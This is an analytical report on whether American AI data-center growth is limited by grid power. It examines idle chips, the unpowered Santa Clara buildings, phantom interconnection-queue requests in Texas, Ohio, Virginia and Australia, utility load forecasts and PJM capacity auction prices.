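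A real test needs a count of working data centers that doesn't start from chip sales. Epoch AI has begun one, using satellite images and company statements. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. But the denominator of that percentage still comes from chip sales, so if 4 percent of all chips were in storage, they would look like part of the 54 percent at sites Epoch AI has not found yet.

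### Delayed, stored or underused

Some delivered chips are always idle because staff must mount the racks, connect coolant and network cables, and test everything before the chips can be used. The number waiting equals the delivery rate multiplied by the average delay. Nvidia's disclosures and Epoch AI's prices imply that about 2.7 million Blackwell GPUs shipped between February and October 2025, or 300,000 a month. If installation took one month, 300,000 GPUs would have been idle at any time even with unlimited power. If it took three months, 900,000 would have been idle, enough to use 2.6 GW.

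A chip stored for lack of power differs from one awaiting normal installation mainly in how long it stays idle. During normal installation, each chip leaves storage after some weeks and a new one takes its place. Chips waiting for a building with power stay in storage for months, which eventually gives their owner reason to postpone deliveries, rent space elsewhere or sell the chips. Nadella did not say how long Microsoft's chips had been in storage.

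Company statements often don't make clear whether chips are running or have only arrived. Amazon, for example, said its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean either.

Low utilization is a separate problem from chips sitting in storage. An installed GPU may do far less than its maximum because it is between jobs, because data from other chips arrive too slowly, or because few customers are online at night. It still takes up rack space, and the operator still has to reserve power for it. Better software or more customers would get more work out of it without more power capacity, but neither would put a stored chip to use. Low average utilization in a survey is therefore almost no evidence of whether chips are in storage for lack of power.

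Electricity use can cause the same confusion. If servers draw an average of 75 percent of their rated maximum, in the middle of the range that Newkirk and colleagues report for long training runs, chips rated at 30 GW would use about 22.5 GW. Someone might mistake the 7.5 GW difference for 2.6 million GB200s that were switched off, even though every chip was running.

### Santa Clara's empty buildings

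The best-documented case of data centers without power is in Santa Clara, California. In *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*, Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported in November that two large buildings there could stay empty for years because the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, was not ready to supply them.

| | Digital Realty's SJC37 | Stack Infrastructure's SVY02A |
|---|---|---|
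| Floor area | 430,000 square feet | 551,000 square feet |
| Planned IT capacity | 48 MW | 48 MW |
| Sought approval | 2019 | 2021 |
| First stage | 8 MW | 12 MW |

Neither building held stranded GPUs. GovTech's *Silicon Valley's AI Boom Hits a Wall* reports that Digital Realty's had no equipment inside. Digital Realty told Gittelsohn and Ma that a shell accounts for 20 to 25 percent of the total construction cost, and that its fully outfitted American data centers cost about $13.3 million per megawatt on average. At that price, a 48 MW building would cost about $640 million, and the company would have spent perhaps $130 to $160 million of that on the shell. The exterior was finished, but the building was still far from the "warm shell" that Nadella wanted.

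Both companies also lacked a tenant when they began building, according to datacenterHawk's *Digital Realty · SJC37* and *STACK Infrastructure · SVY02A*. STACK Infrastructure's *48MW of Flexible Capacity in the Center of Innovation* (2024), a sales brochure, offered 12 MW for immediate lease, with power already committed by the utility. STACK planned to fit out the first 6 MW once a customer signed. A quarter of the building was therefore empty at least partly for lack of a customer, and only the other 36 MW clearly depended on a bigger grid.

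The shortage behind that was real and publicly known. Silicon Valley Power's director told state lawmakers in January 2026 that the utility had warned customers of limited capacity since 2021, according to the American Public Power Association. The utility now agrees with each large customer on a schedule for increasing its supply in steps. It expects its peak demand to grow from about 740 MW to 1,300 MW within five to ten years. Developers who build anyway are betting that the power will come. "Sometimes we're a little early. But we're typically not late," Digital Realty's spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma.

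The wait has also grown longer than press reports suggested. The utility told reporters that its $450 million upgrade would be complete in 2028, but Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2025), dated November 4, already listed 2029 completion dates for two of the main substations. Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2026), from July, scheduled both for mid-2029, a third substation and a new transmission line into the city by mid-2028, and a second line for June 2030. By January, the utility had put the program's cost at about $570 million.

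Some power could come sooner. Digital Realty was working with the utility to get electricity before 2028, and Stack said its agreement covered existing power and new power arriving through 2027. In April 2026, Silicon Valley Power (2026) announced a trial with Emerald AI to test whether data centers can free up capacity on the existing grid by adjusting their consumption. Neither owner seems to have announced since then that its building has full power. Cleanview, a project tracker, lists Stack's building as planned for 2028, though its entries for the site are inconsistent.

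The two buildings together would hold about 46,000 GB200 GPUs, less than half a percent of the chips behind Epoch AI's 30 GW. The buildings were also meant for a market that depends more on location than AI training does. Gittelsohn and Ma explain that data centers like these mostly serve nearby cloud customers, such as high-frequency traders, who pay extra for fast responses and can't easily use a site in another state.

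Santa Clara is therefore good evidence that a favored location can run out of grid capacity, but weak evidence that the country has. Silicon Valley added 25 MW of data-center capacity in the year to June 2025, while Atlanta added 969 MW, according to GovTech, citing the real-estate broker CBRE. In the first half of 2026, only 1.4 percent of the 10.9 GW of ready-to-use capacity in the main American markets, or about 150 MW, was vacant, as Vincent reports in *CBRE* (2026). Some leased halls may also be unused, however, because their tenants are still waiting for chips.

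## Interconnection queues and how much of them is real

Santa Clara's shortage involved two buildings and a city utility. The figures people cite for the whole country are far larger and come from interconnection queues, the lists of projects that have requested a grid connection. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that by August 2026, data centers and other large users in Texas had requested about 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid.

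Companies cannot be planning to build all of that soon. At the prices given earlier for GB200 racks and outfitted data centers, a gigawatt costs roughly $25 billion, including about $15 billion for the racks. Data centers make up about 90 percent of the Texas requests, or 427 GW, and would cost more than $10 trillion to build. That is about fifteen times the $700 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were together spending in 2026. Still, real projects can wait years for power even when the queue is full of projects that nobody will build.

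### How a data center gets connected

A developer first contacts the local utility, naming a site, an amount of power and a date. The utility then runs a load study, the simulation of peak demand described earlier, and quotes a price for the upgrades. If the developer accepts, it signs a contract and puts up a deposit or a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. The utility orders equipment and builds the substation and lines. Finally, it turns on the power, often in stages.

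Studies take up much of the wait, partly because utilities have to repeat them. Until 2026, Texas utilities studied each large load separately, as ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) explains. (The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs the state's main grid, and the PUCT is the state's utility commission.) Suppose a substation has 300 MW to spare and three data centers apply for 200 MW each. The first fits, the second needs a new transformer, and the third needs a new line as well. If the first developer drops out, the second project fits without the transformer and the third may not need the line, so the utility has to redo both studies. Works in Progress describes an extreme case involving a power plant, in which a restudy raised a wind farm's grid costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

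Construction causes further delays. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, describe utilities that promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they cannot get transformers, high-voltage breakers or network upgrades sooner. The utility often pays no penalty. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of the data-center and energy markets and so gains from interest in the subject, but the complaint matches what happened in Santa Clara.

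Price plays almost no part in who gets connected to the grid first. For power plants, Works in Progress traces this to the early 2000s, when regulators feared that utilities would favor their own plants over those of new competitors. The grid had plenty of spare capacity then, and a nearly free, first-come, first-served queue seemed simple and fair. Utilities must also generally, by law, serve every customer in their territory at regulated rates, so they cannot sell customers an earlier place in the queue to the highest bidder.

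Works in Progress proposes letting developers bid for places in small groups of projects that get faster studies. It argues that developers know things regulators don't, such as whether the neighbors are angry, and would bid less for doubtful projects. The idea is harder to apply to electricity users, because AI companies could outbid almost any factory or housing development. But an auction would at least produce a price for early connection, so outsiders wouldn't have to judge the shortage only from waiting times and the length of the queue.

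### Power plants wait in a different queue

The most quoted queue figure, about 2,300 GW at the end of 2024, is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's count of the power plants and batteries waiting to connect to American grids. This generator queue measures proposed supply, while data centers' own requests appear in large-load queues, which measure demand. Press accounts nonetheless often cite the generator figure as proof that data centers cannot get connected.

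The waits are much better documented for generators:

| | Power plants | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Request to operation | Median under 20 months in 2005, 55 months in 2023 | No national median; up to seven years in Northern Virginia |
| Request to signed agreement | Median 34.2 months for agreements signed in 2023 | No national median |
| Withdrawals | 72 percent of requests since 2000 | No national rate |

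The generator figures come from Works in Progress and the Virginia figure from CSIS. The seven-year wait in Virginia is the top of a range in the country's most crowded market, so it is a poor guide to a typical wait.

Generator withdrawals show that requests in any kind of queue may not become real projects. According to Works in Progress, nearly 40 percent of generator withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the stage when developers learn what their upgrades will cost. Many of these developers had probably entered the queue to find out the price, since there was no cheaper way to learn it.

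The two queues affect each other because a new data center needs power plants as well as wires. Jeff Martin, head of the energy company Sempra, said Texas had close to 500 GW of generation waiting and over 400 GW of large loads, according to Utility Dive. Faster studies would solve much of the problem if slow connections were all that kept those plants from serving those loads.

Evidence from PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, suggests they would not be enough. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that plants totaling about 57 GW there have finished their studies and have received or signed connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants, mostly because of refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. Works in Progress calls PJM's queue the slowest in the country. Both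 accounts can be right, since a plant can wait years for its agreement and then fail for another reason.

### From request to running load in Texas

Texas publishes the clearest breakdown of a large-load queue. ERCOT (2026) reported these figures in its monthly report for April:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
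| Connection requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the requested power had no approved or pending study. An ERCOT official told the grid operator's board that "we don't expect all of those will materialize", according to Utility Dive.

Most of the queue is too new for the 1.3 percent energized so far to show how many requests will eventually become running data centers. The queue stood at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. A large data center that applied in early 2026 could hardly be running by April. The 5.9 GW of energized load equals about 9 percent of the 63 GW queue from late 2024. This is only a rough guide, because some of that load was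 already running by then and some of the older requests are still under construction.

ERCOT's definitions also make its stages hard to compare. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures energized projects by the most power each site has actually drawn, but projects at other stages by the power developers requested. A data center that requested 500 MW and has so far drawn at most 200 MW therefore appears to have shrunk by 300 MW, although it may still be adding servers.

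The same document shows that "no studies submitted" is a misleading label. If ERCOT approves only part of a project's request, it moves the remaining megawatts back into that category. Some of the 321 GW may therefore belong to serious projects whose full request the grid could not accommodate. ERCOT does not say how much.

The queue's growth is also a poor measure of demand. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reports that the total passed 410 GW in spring 2026 because of requests that a single utility, Oncor, passed on to ERCOT. Developers also had a reason to file early, because stricter entry rules were coming.

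### Four meanings of a serious request

In June 2026, the Texas commission approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all sufficiently advanced projects of 75 MW or more together. The entry rules prompted analysts and utilities to estimate how many requests were serious, and their estimates differ widely.

*ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reports that the data company Enverus examined 197 projects. Enverus expected 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, to qualify, and thought another 62, totaling 37 GW, would have to wait for a later batch. But the Houston utility CenterPoint alone expected 14 GW to be eligible, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). Data Center Frontier reports that AEP Texas had 41 GW under contract through 2030. Before the final rules came out, Oncor had sent ERCOT a forecast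 of about 127 GW of qualifying load.

Those three utilities' figures add up to 182 GW, more than eight times Enverus's estimate for the whole state and about twice the grid's record demand. The utilities' total is so much higher than Enverus's estimate mainly because the figures count different things. Enverus estimated which projects could meet a set of near-term deadlines, while AEP Texas counted customers that had shown they could pay, funded construction in advance and proved control of a site. A project that meets AEP's criteria can still miss ERCOT's deadline.

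### Virginia's contracts and PJM's missing count

Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, had about 47 GW of "contracted" data-center capacity in fall 2025, up from 40 GW in December 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Dominion sorts these contracts into stages of commitment. Under a substation engineering letter, the customer pays Dominion to design the connection. A construction letter covers equipment and building work. An electric service agreement, the strongest commitment, sets the terms for buying power.

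All of these count toward the 47 GW, so "contracted" can mean that a developer has agreed to pay for engineering drawings. That is a firmer commitment than an inquiry, but much weaker than agreeing to buy electricity for a decade.

Dominion's data-center contracts cover eleven times the demand it bills for. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a slide deck by the director of Dominion's data-center practice, puts billing demand at 4.2 GW for 2025. Seven of the 54 data-center customers accounted for 72 percent of demand that year. Because so few companies use most of the power, developers without a tenant are often competing for the same customers, and only some of them can succeed.

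Dominion's territory lies inside PJM, but PJM does not appear to publish a count of large loads by stage. Data centers apply to their local utilities, and each utility keeps its own list. Adding up these lists to get a regional total counts a project twice if its developer has applied in both Virginia and Ohio. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, questioned in June 2026 whether PJM's rules were detailed enough about the application process for large loads and how PJM should study them.

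### What happened when Ohio charged for a place

AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and its suburbs, stopped signing new data-center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission system there was running out of capacity. Developers kept submitting requests, which reached about 30 GW.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. Developers must also prove that they can afford this, and must pay a fee if they cancel. Requests fell to about 13 GW.

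Some of the 17 GW that left the queue, 57 percent of the total, surely was never serious, since a developer with no tenant would be foolish to promise twelve years of payments. But requiring those payments also drives away real projects. A company unsure of its needs in 2035 might prefer a state with easier terms, or build its own power plant. Meta is building its Prometheus campus in New Albany, outside Columbus, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid. Companies that make this choice drop off a utility's list but still need just as much electricity.

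The remaining 13 GW equals about two-thirds of the average combined draw of all U.S. data centers in 2023. These were still requests, and more developers could drop out before signing. But even if developers withdrew half of that capacity, AEP would have to serve 6 or 7 GW in central Ohio, where it had stopped signing agreements for lack of transmission.

Strict terms don't always shrink a queue this much. AEP's sister company in Texas also requires money and proof from developers, yet in early 2026 it had 78 active data-center requests totaling 52 GW, on top of the general rush in that state, according to Data Center Frontier. Either far more of the Texas projects are real, or the Texas terms are easier to meet. The second explanation is plausible because Ohio requires minimum payments over a long period.

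### Australia's six in seven

Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the data-center capacity requested in Australia is "phantom demand". Network companies had reported 44 GW of requests to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) in the first half of 2025, but Oxford Economics expected only 6 GW to be needed.

The calculation works as follows:

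1. AEMO asked the network companies which requests they found credible. They judged 14 GW unlikely to proceed, which left 30 GW.
2. AEMO applied its standard tests for large industrial projects, which look at the state of the project, its grid connection and its supporting evidence. The analysts also removed duplicates. If a tenant wanted a 200 MW site and three developers each filed a request in order to bid for it, they kept one. Together these steps left 7.9 GW.
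3. Oxford Economics compared this with AEMO's forecast of demand. It expected new data centers to draw an average of 2.8 GW by the 2058 financial year. Data centers typically use about 48 percent of the capacity they request, because they ask for enough to cover their peaks and add a safety margin. Dividing 2.8 by 0.48 gives about 6 GW.

The last step is weak evidence about speculation because it labels whatever exceeds a demand forecast as phantom. With a higher forecast, fewer projects would have been labeled that way. Without this step, the phantom share is still 82 percent, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

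The tests in the second step matter more. They measure a project's progress, so a genuine project that began six months ago may fail because it has no permits yet. Oxford Economics doesn't say how much of the 22 GW removed in this step was duplicate and how much was early. This matters because an early project may qualify later, whereas two of three rival bids for the same tenant never will.

Amazon Web Services commissioned the research. Amazon builds data centers in Australia and competes for grid connections with developers who have no tenants, so it benefits if planners take those developers less seriously. But AEMO and the network companies did much of the screening, and they would still have to keep the power supply reliable if they dismissed too many requests.

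### A fake queue can hide a real shortage

Suppose ten companies each want a 1 GW data center in a region with room for five. If utilities answered requests within weeks, each company would apply once and the queue would be 10 GW. If answers take years and many are unfavorable, each company might apply in four places within the region. The queue is then 40 GW and 75 percent of it is phantom, but five companies still go without power.

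Now suppose the region has room for fifteen projects. The companies might still apply in four places each, because they don't know how much room there is until the studies are done. The queue is again 40 GW and 75 percent phantom, but all ten companies get connected. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the ten real projects with the room on the grid, since the phantom share is the same in both.

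Requests that are cheap to file lengthen the queue and slow the studies, and slow studies give developers more reason to file spare requests. A long queue is therefore decent evidence that connecting is slow and uncertain, but it doesn't reliably show how much power AI companies need.

Spending gives a rough ceiling on that need. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the $700 billion that the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026 would pay for at most 28 GW worldwide, and some of the money went to other things. That figure leaves out other companies that build data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who track individual buildings, expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026. Both numbers are far smaller than the Texas queue.

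Even if every phantom request disappeared, the remaining projects could still need more power than the grid can supply on schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that new power plants add barely 15 GW a year of capacity that American grid operators can count on at peak demand, and some of that has to serve other users. They also estimate that spare capacity across the country was close to zero in mid-2026 and would turn negative in 2027.

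That estimate has weaknesses. It compares data centers' power needs with the supply left over at peak demand, so it is less relevant to sites that can cut their consumption at those hours or run their own power plants. A national figure also obscures regions with spare capacity, and the firm behind the estimate says that skilled developers find capacity that utilities didn't know they had. The firm's forecast of data-center construction comes from models it sells.

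Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that utilities often miss their dates for delivering power, even to customers with multibillion-dollar commitments. If speculative requests were the whole problem, these customers would get power on time once utilities set those requests aside. The delays therefore point to a real shortage of connections, at least in the places those customers chose. The reported delays come largely from missing equipment and unfinished grid upgrades, which more power plants alone would not fix.

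### New rules and what they will reveal

Texas has done the most to screen its queue. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires developers of loads of 75 MW or more to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show control of the site and disclose overlapping requests. The minimum fee alone will deter few developers, since it is less than 0.001% of the cost of a 1 GW data center. The disclosure rule is more useful because it lets ERCOT find duplicate requests within Texas, though it can't identify a Texas project that is also on a list in Ohio.

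Batch Zero should produce more useful evidence. Under its *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026), ERCOT will test all qualifying projects against models of the grid for each summer from 2028 to 2032, including hours with no solar power. It will then allocate the available transmission capacity among them by year. Comparing the capacity requested for serious projects with the capacity allocated to them would show how short of connections Texas is, without any guess about the phantom share.

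On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center request in Texas's interconnection queue and threatened to deny access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances and water use (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting the projects and sent utilities provisional decisions on September 3 (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026). It classified some projects as "base load", required others to compete for capacity in the study, and excluded the rest. ERCOT was aiming to file its audit report on December 10, according to Utility Dive. The final transmission plan is due in fall 2027.

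The federal effort is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, the Department of Energy told FERC to write rules for connecting large loads to the transmission grid in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" way (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). FERC decided against a single national rule and, on June 18, 2026, ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. ERCOT is not among them because its grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. The orders themselves changed no rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

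PJM had already proposed its own plan, which would have let it cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Federal reform is slow partly because a data center needs both the transmission grid, which FERC oversees, and retail electricity service, which states regulate.

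Five of the grid operators had filed new proposals by mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focus on flexible loads, data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on these plans. If it accepts PJM's, data centers and the plants meant to supply them would go through the same study, and PJM would have a basis for the regional count of large loads it now lacks.

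## Utility load forecasts and the prices they drive

A utility has to order power plants and lines years before a new data center needs them, and it can't build for every request in its queue. So it estimates how much of the requested power customers will use, and in which year. Regulators approve spending based on this load forecast. In PJM's region, the forecast also feeds into an auction that sets part of the electricity bill for about 66 million people.

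### From requests to a forecast

Forecasters discount the requests in several ways. They weight each project by its probability of being built, because developers will drop some. Data centers take several years to fill with servers, so forecasters also apply a ramp schedule, which is the share of its full size a data center should reach each year. Operators also tend to ask for more power than they use. An analysis by the Californian utility PG&E found that data centers' peak demand averaged only about 67 percent of their nameplate load, according to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the energy consultancy E3.

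Suppose ten developers each request 300 MW, or 3,000 MW in all, and the utility wants to know their peak demand in 2030:

| Assumptions | Forecast peak in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Half get built, reach 60% of full size by 2030, and peak at 67% of what they requested | 603 MW |
| The same, but 70% get built | 844 MW |
| The same, but they reach 80% of full size | 804 MW |
| The same, but they peak at 90% of their request | 810 MW |
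| All three changes | 1,512 MW |

A utility could defend any of these changes. Together they multiply the forecast by 2.5 without a single new request.

The load factor, average use as a share of the maximum, converts peak demand into energy. It affects how much fuel power plants burn and how much electricity the utility sells, but not how many plants the utility needs at the peak. A peak of 603 MW means 4.8 TWh a year at a load factor of 90 percent and 3.7 TWh at 70 percent. Bessasparis and colleagues write that many planners assume more than 90 percent. In meter readings from one large utility's territory, they found only two data centers above 90 percent of their reported peak, and fewer than half above 80 percent.

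Utilities also differ in how they choose the weights. Georgia Power estimates the chances that each project will pick Georgia, choose Georgia Power as its supplier, open on time and reach its planned size, then runs a simulation thousands of times and uses the median result. AEP Ohio counts only customers that have signed agreements, and Dominion blends high-growth and low-growth cases. A national total that sums such forecasts therefore combines numbers that mean different things.

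Simulations can also make a forecast look more certain than it is if they treat projects as independent. If ten projects each have an independent 50 percent chance, between three and seven of them will go ahead about nine times in ten. But data-center projects often depend on the same few tenants and the same AI boom. In the extreme case, either all ten go ahead or none do. The average is still five, but a utility that builds for five will have planned for five projects too many or five too few.

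### How much new load by 2030

In November 2025, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that utilities' forecasts totaled about 90 GW of new data-center load by 2030, compared with about 65 GW in market analysts' forecasts. Duplicate requests are an obvious possible cause of the 25 GW gap.

EPRI, the power industry's research institute, published scenarios in 2026 in which data centers use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) puts their 2023 share at about 4.4 percent. If total consumption stayed at its 2023 level, data centers would draw an average of 41 to 78 GW in EPRI's scenarios, up from 20 GW. At a load factor of 75 percent, their peak demand would grow by roughly 28 to 77 GW. The analysts' 65 GW falls within that range. The utilities' 90 GW is above it, although a 10 percent rise in total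 consumption would lift the top of the range to about 87 GW.

The utilities' figure is high but not absurd. It averages 18 GW a year over five years, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026.

Koomey, a longtime researcher of computing's energy use, wrote his report with the group GridLab. Its key points don't offer a rival forecast. They warn regulators that people have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades, and advise checking the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. That record is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that current forecasts are wrong. By Koomey's own figures, data centers' share of American electricity more than doubled between 2020 and 2023.

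*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a PJM forecast that summer peak demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036. In August 2026, PJM said data-center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

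### Forecasts that shrank within months

Poor data make it hard to compare old forecasts with the load that later appeared. Bessasparis and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete national inventory of data centers and their electricity use. Before 2023, most grid operators outside the main hubs didn't track data centers separately, so they have few old data center forecasts to check.

The best-known precedent concerns electricity demand in general. Bessasparis and colleagues describe how American utilities in the 1970s assumed that two decades of steady growth would continue and committed billions of dollars to nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. Energy prices then quadrupled, demand growth slowed sharply, and customers paid for idle plants. A group of utilities in Washington State defaulted on its bonds.

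Recent forecasts have also changed quickly. Georgia Power's expected large-load additions fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025, as projects left its pipeline. Most of the drop was in load expected further in the future, and load from projects due to start between the winters of 2028 and 2029 fell by only 1.4 GW. Bessasparis and colleagues also quote staff testimony that data centers were "primarily underperforming expectations", partly because of cancellations and delays.

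Exelon, which owns the utilities serving Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, classes some of its expected data-center load as "high probability". By July 2026 that load had fallen 40 percent to 11 GW, which implies about 18 GW before. Howland (2026) reports in *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* that Exelon's chief financial officer credited new transmission service agreements with weeding out speculative projects. The "high probability" label was evidently unreliable before customers had to sign these agreements.

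As in AEP Ohio's queue, some of the load that disappears from the forecast may be real demand. A data center whose transformer arrives two years late also drops out of the forecast for 2028. A utility can overestimate load because its customers overstated their plans or because it couldn't supply them in time, and the second kind of error results from the power shortage.

### London Economics' chip test

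A consultancy tried to show in July 2025 that the forecasts were physically impossible. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) compares the forecasts with the number of AI chips the world could make. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the data-center forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77 percent of the American power sector, using the low case where there was one. The total rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW.
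2. Estimate the power per chip, including cooling and other equipment. This comes to about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 in 2030.
3. Divide the new load by the power per chip. The forecasts would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million over six years.
4. Project world supply. The consultancy starts from 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023 and adds 19 percent for 2024, 11 percent for 2025, 10 percent a year through 2028, and 7.6 percent a year after that. Output reaches 7.9 million in 2030, and the six-year total is enough for 63 GW.

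Meeting the forecasts would therefore require 90 percent of the world's new chips, or 57 GW out of 63 GW. The United States accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand. If it kept a half share, it would have enough chips for only about 32 GW of the 57 GW. This comparison understates the gap in one respect, because it leaves out regions without published forecasts. Scaling 57 GW up to the whole country gives 74 GW, more than the entire world supply.

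Step 4 is the weak point because most of the growth rates come from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for cars, phones and washing machines. Output of AI chips was growing much faster. London Economics International's figures allow for about 5.1 million chips worldwide in 2025, needing 7.7 GW. But the roughly 2.7 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia shipped between February and October 2025 would need about 7.8 GW, at 2,900 watts each. That is more than the worldwide figure for the full year, before counting Nvidia's older chips or those from Google, Amazon and AMD.

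Nvidia's shipments also exceeded London Economics International's supply estimate when measured in silicon. That measure matters because the estimate is based on silicon, and factories make fewer chips when each chip is larger. A Blackwell GPU uses more power than the older H100, but it also contains two large dies where the H100 has one. The conclusion that world chip supply ruled out the forecasts therefore doesn't hold, although the forecasts may still be too high for other reasons.

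The test also matters to the dispute over power and chips because it assumes that data centers will run out of chips before they use the electricity utilities forecast. Someone who believes that chips are plentiful and electricity scarce therefore cannot use it to dismiss the forecasts. In the same month, Amazon was telling investors that its biggest constraint was power. London Economics International also argues in the paper that late deliveries of gas turbines and transformers will slow the growth of load. Shortages of chips and of power equipment are both reasons to expect less load than utilities forecast, but only one can be the binding constraint at a given site and time.

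The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental law group, commissioned the paper. The group has an interest in questioning high forecasts, which help utilities justify new gas plants and pipelines. The paper warns that other customers would pay for them if the data centers never came. Utilities have at least as strong an interest in high forecasts, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build. A utility that owns power plants therefore has little reason to doubt a forecast that calls for more of them.

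### How a forecast becomes a price in PJM

PJM pays power plants for being available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. To decide how much capacity to buy, it forecasts the year's peak demand and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Plant owners then offer their plants at a price they choose, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Normally every accepted plant in an area gets the same price. PJM also uses a demand curve, which lets the price rise when there isn't enough capacity to meet the target.

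Old and new plants get the same price, so a small shortage is very expensive. An extra $100 per megawatt-day on 135,000 MW costs $4.9 billion a year, even if no new plants are built.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results for the last eleven delivery years, which run from June to May:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the cap | Total, $ billion |
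|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | | 10.9 |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | | 7.0 |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | | 7.0 |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | | 9.3 |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | | 3.9 |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | | 2.2 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 16.4 |

The often-quoted ninefold price jump between 2024/25 and 2025/26 starts from the lowest price in the table. The latest price is about twice that of 2018/19, and the total is 50 percent higher. The totals aren't fully comparable because Dominion's territory, which had been outside the auction, rejoined for 2025/26, when PJM also changed how it rates the capacity of plants.

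Prices since 2026/27 look flat because all three auctions ended at a cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In PJM's simulations, the price would have risen by another 43 percent between 2026/27 and 2028/29 without the cap. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the first auction and $9.9 billion in the second. In PJM's simulation for 2028/29, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more without the cap, although plant owners might then have made different offers.

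PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than its target in the July 2026 auction, which left a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of 20 percent. Despite high prices, new plants and upgrades to old ones added only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction.

According to Lahvis and colleagues, a price that lasts one year is a poor basis for financing a plant that will run for decades. Developers also face slow permits, scarce equipment and changing auction rules, and they don't know whether the forecast load will come. An unreliable forecast can therefore raise prices by adding expected demand and keep them high by discouraging investment in new supply.

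### Did data centers raise prices, or forecasts of them?

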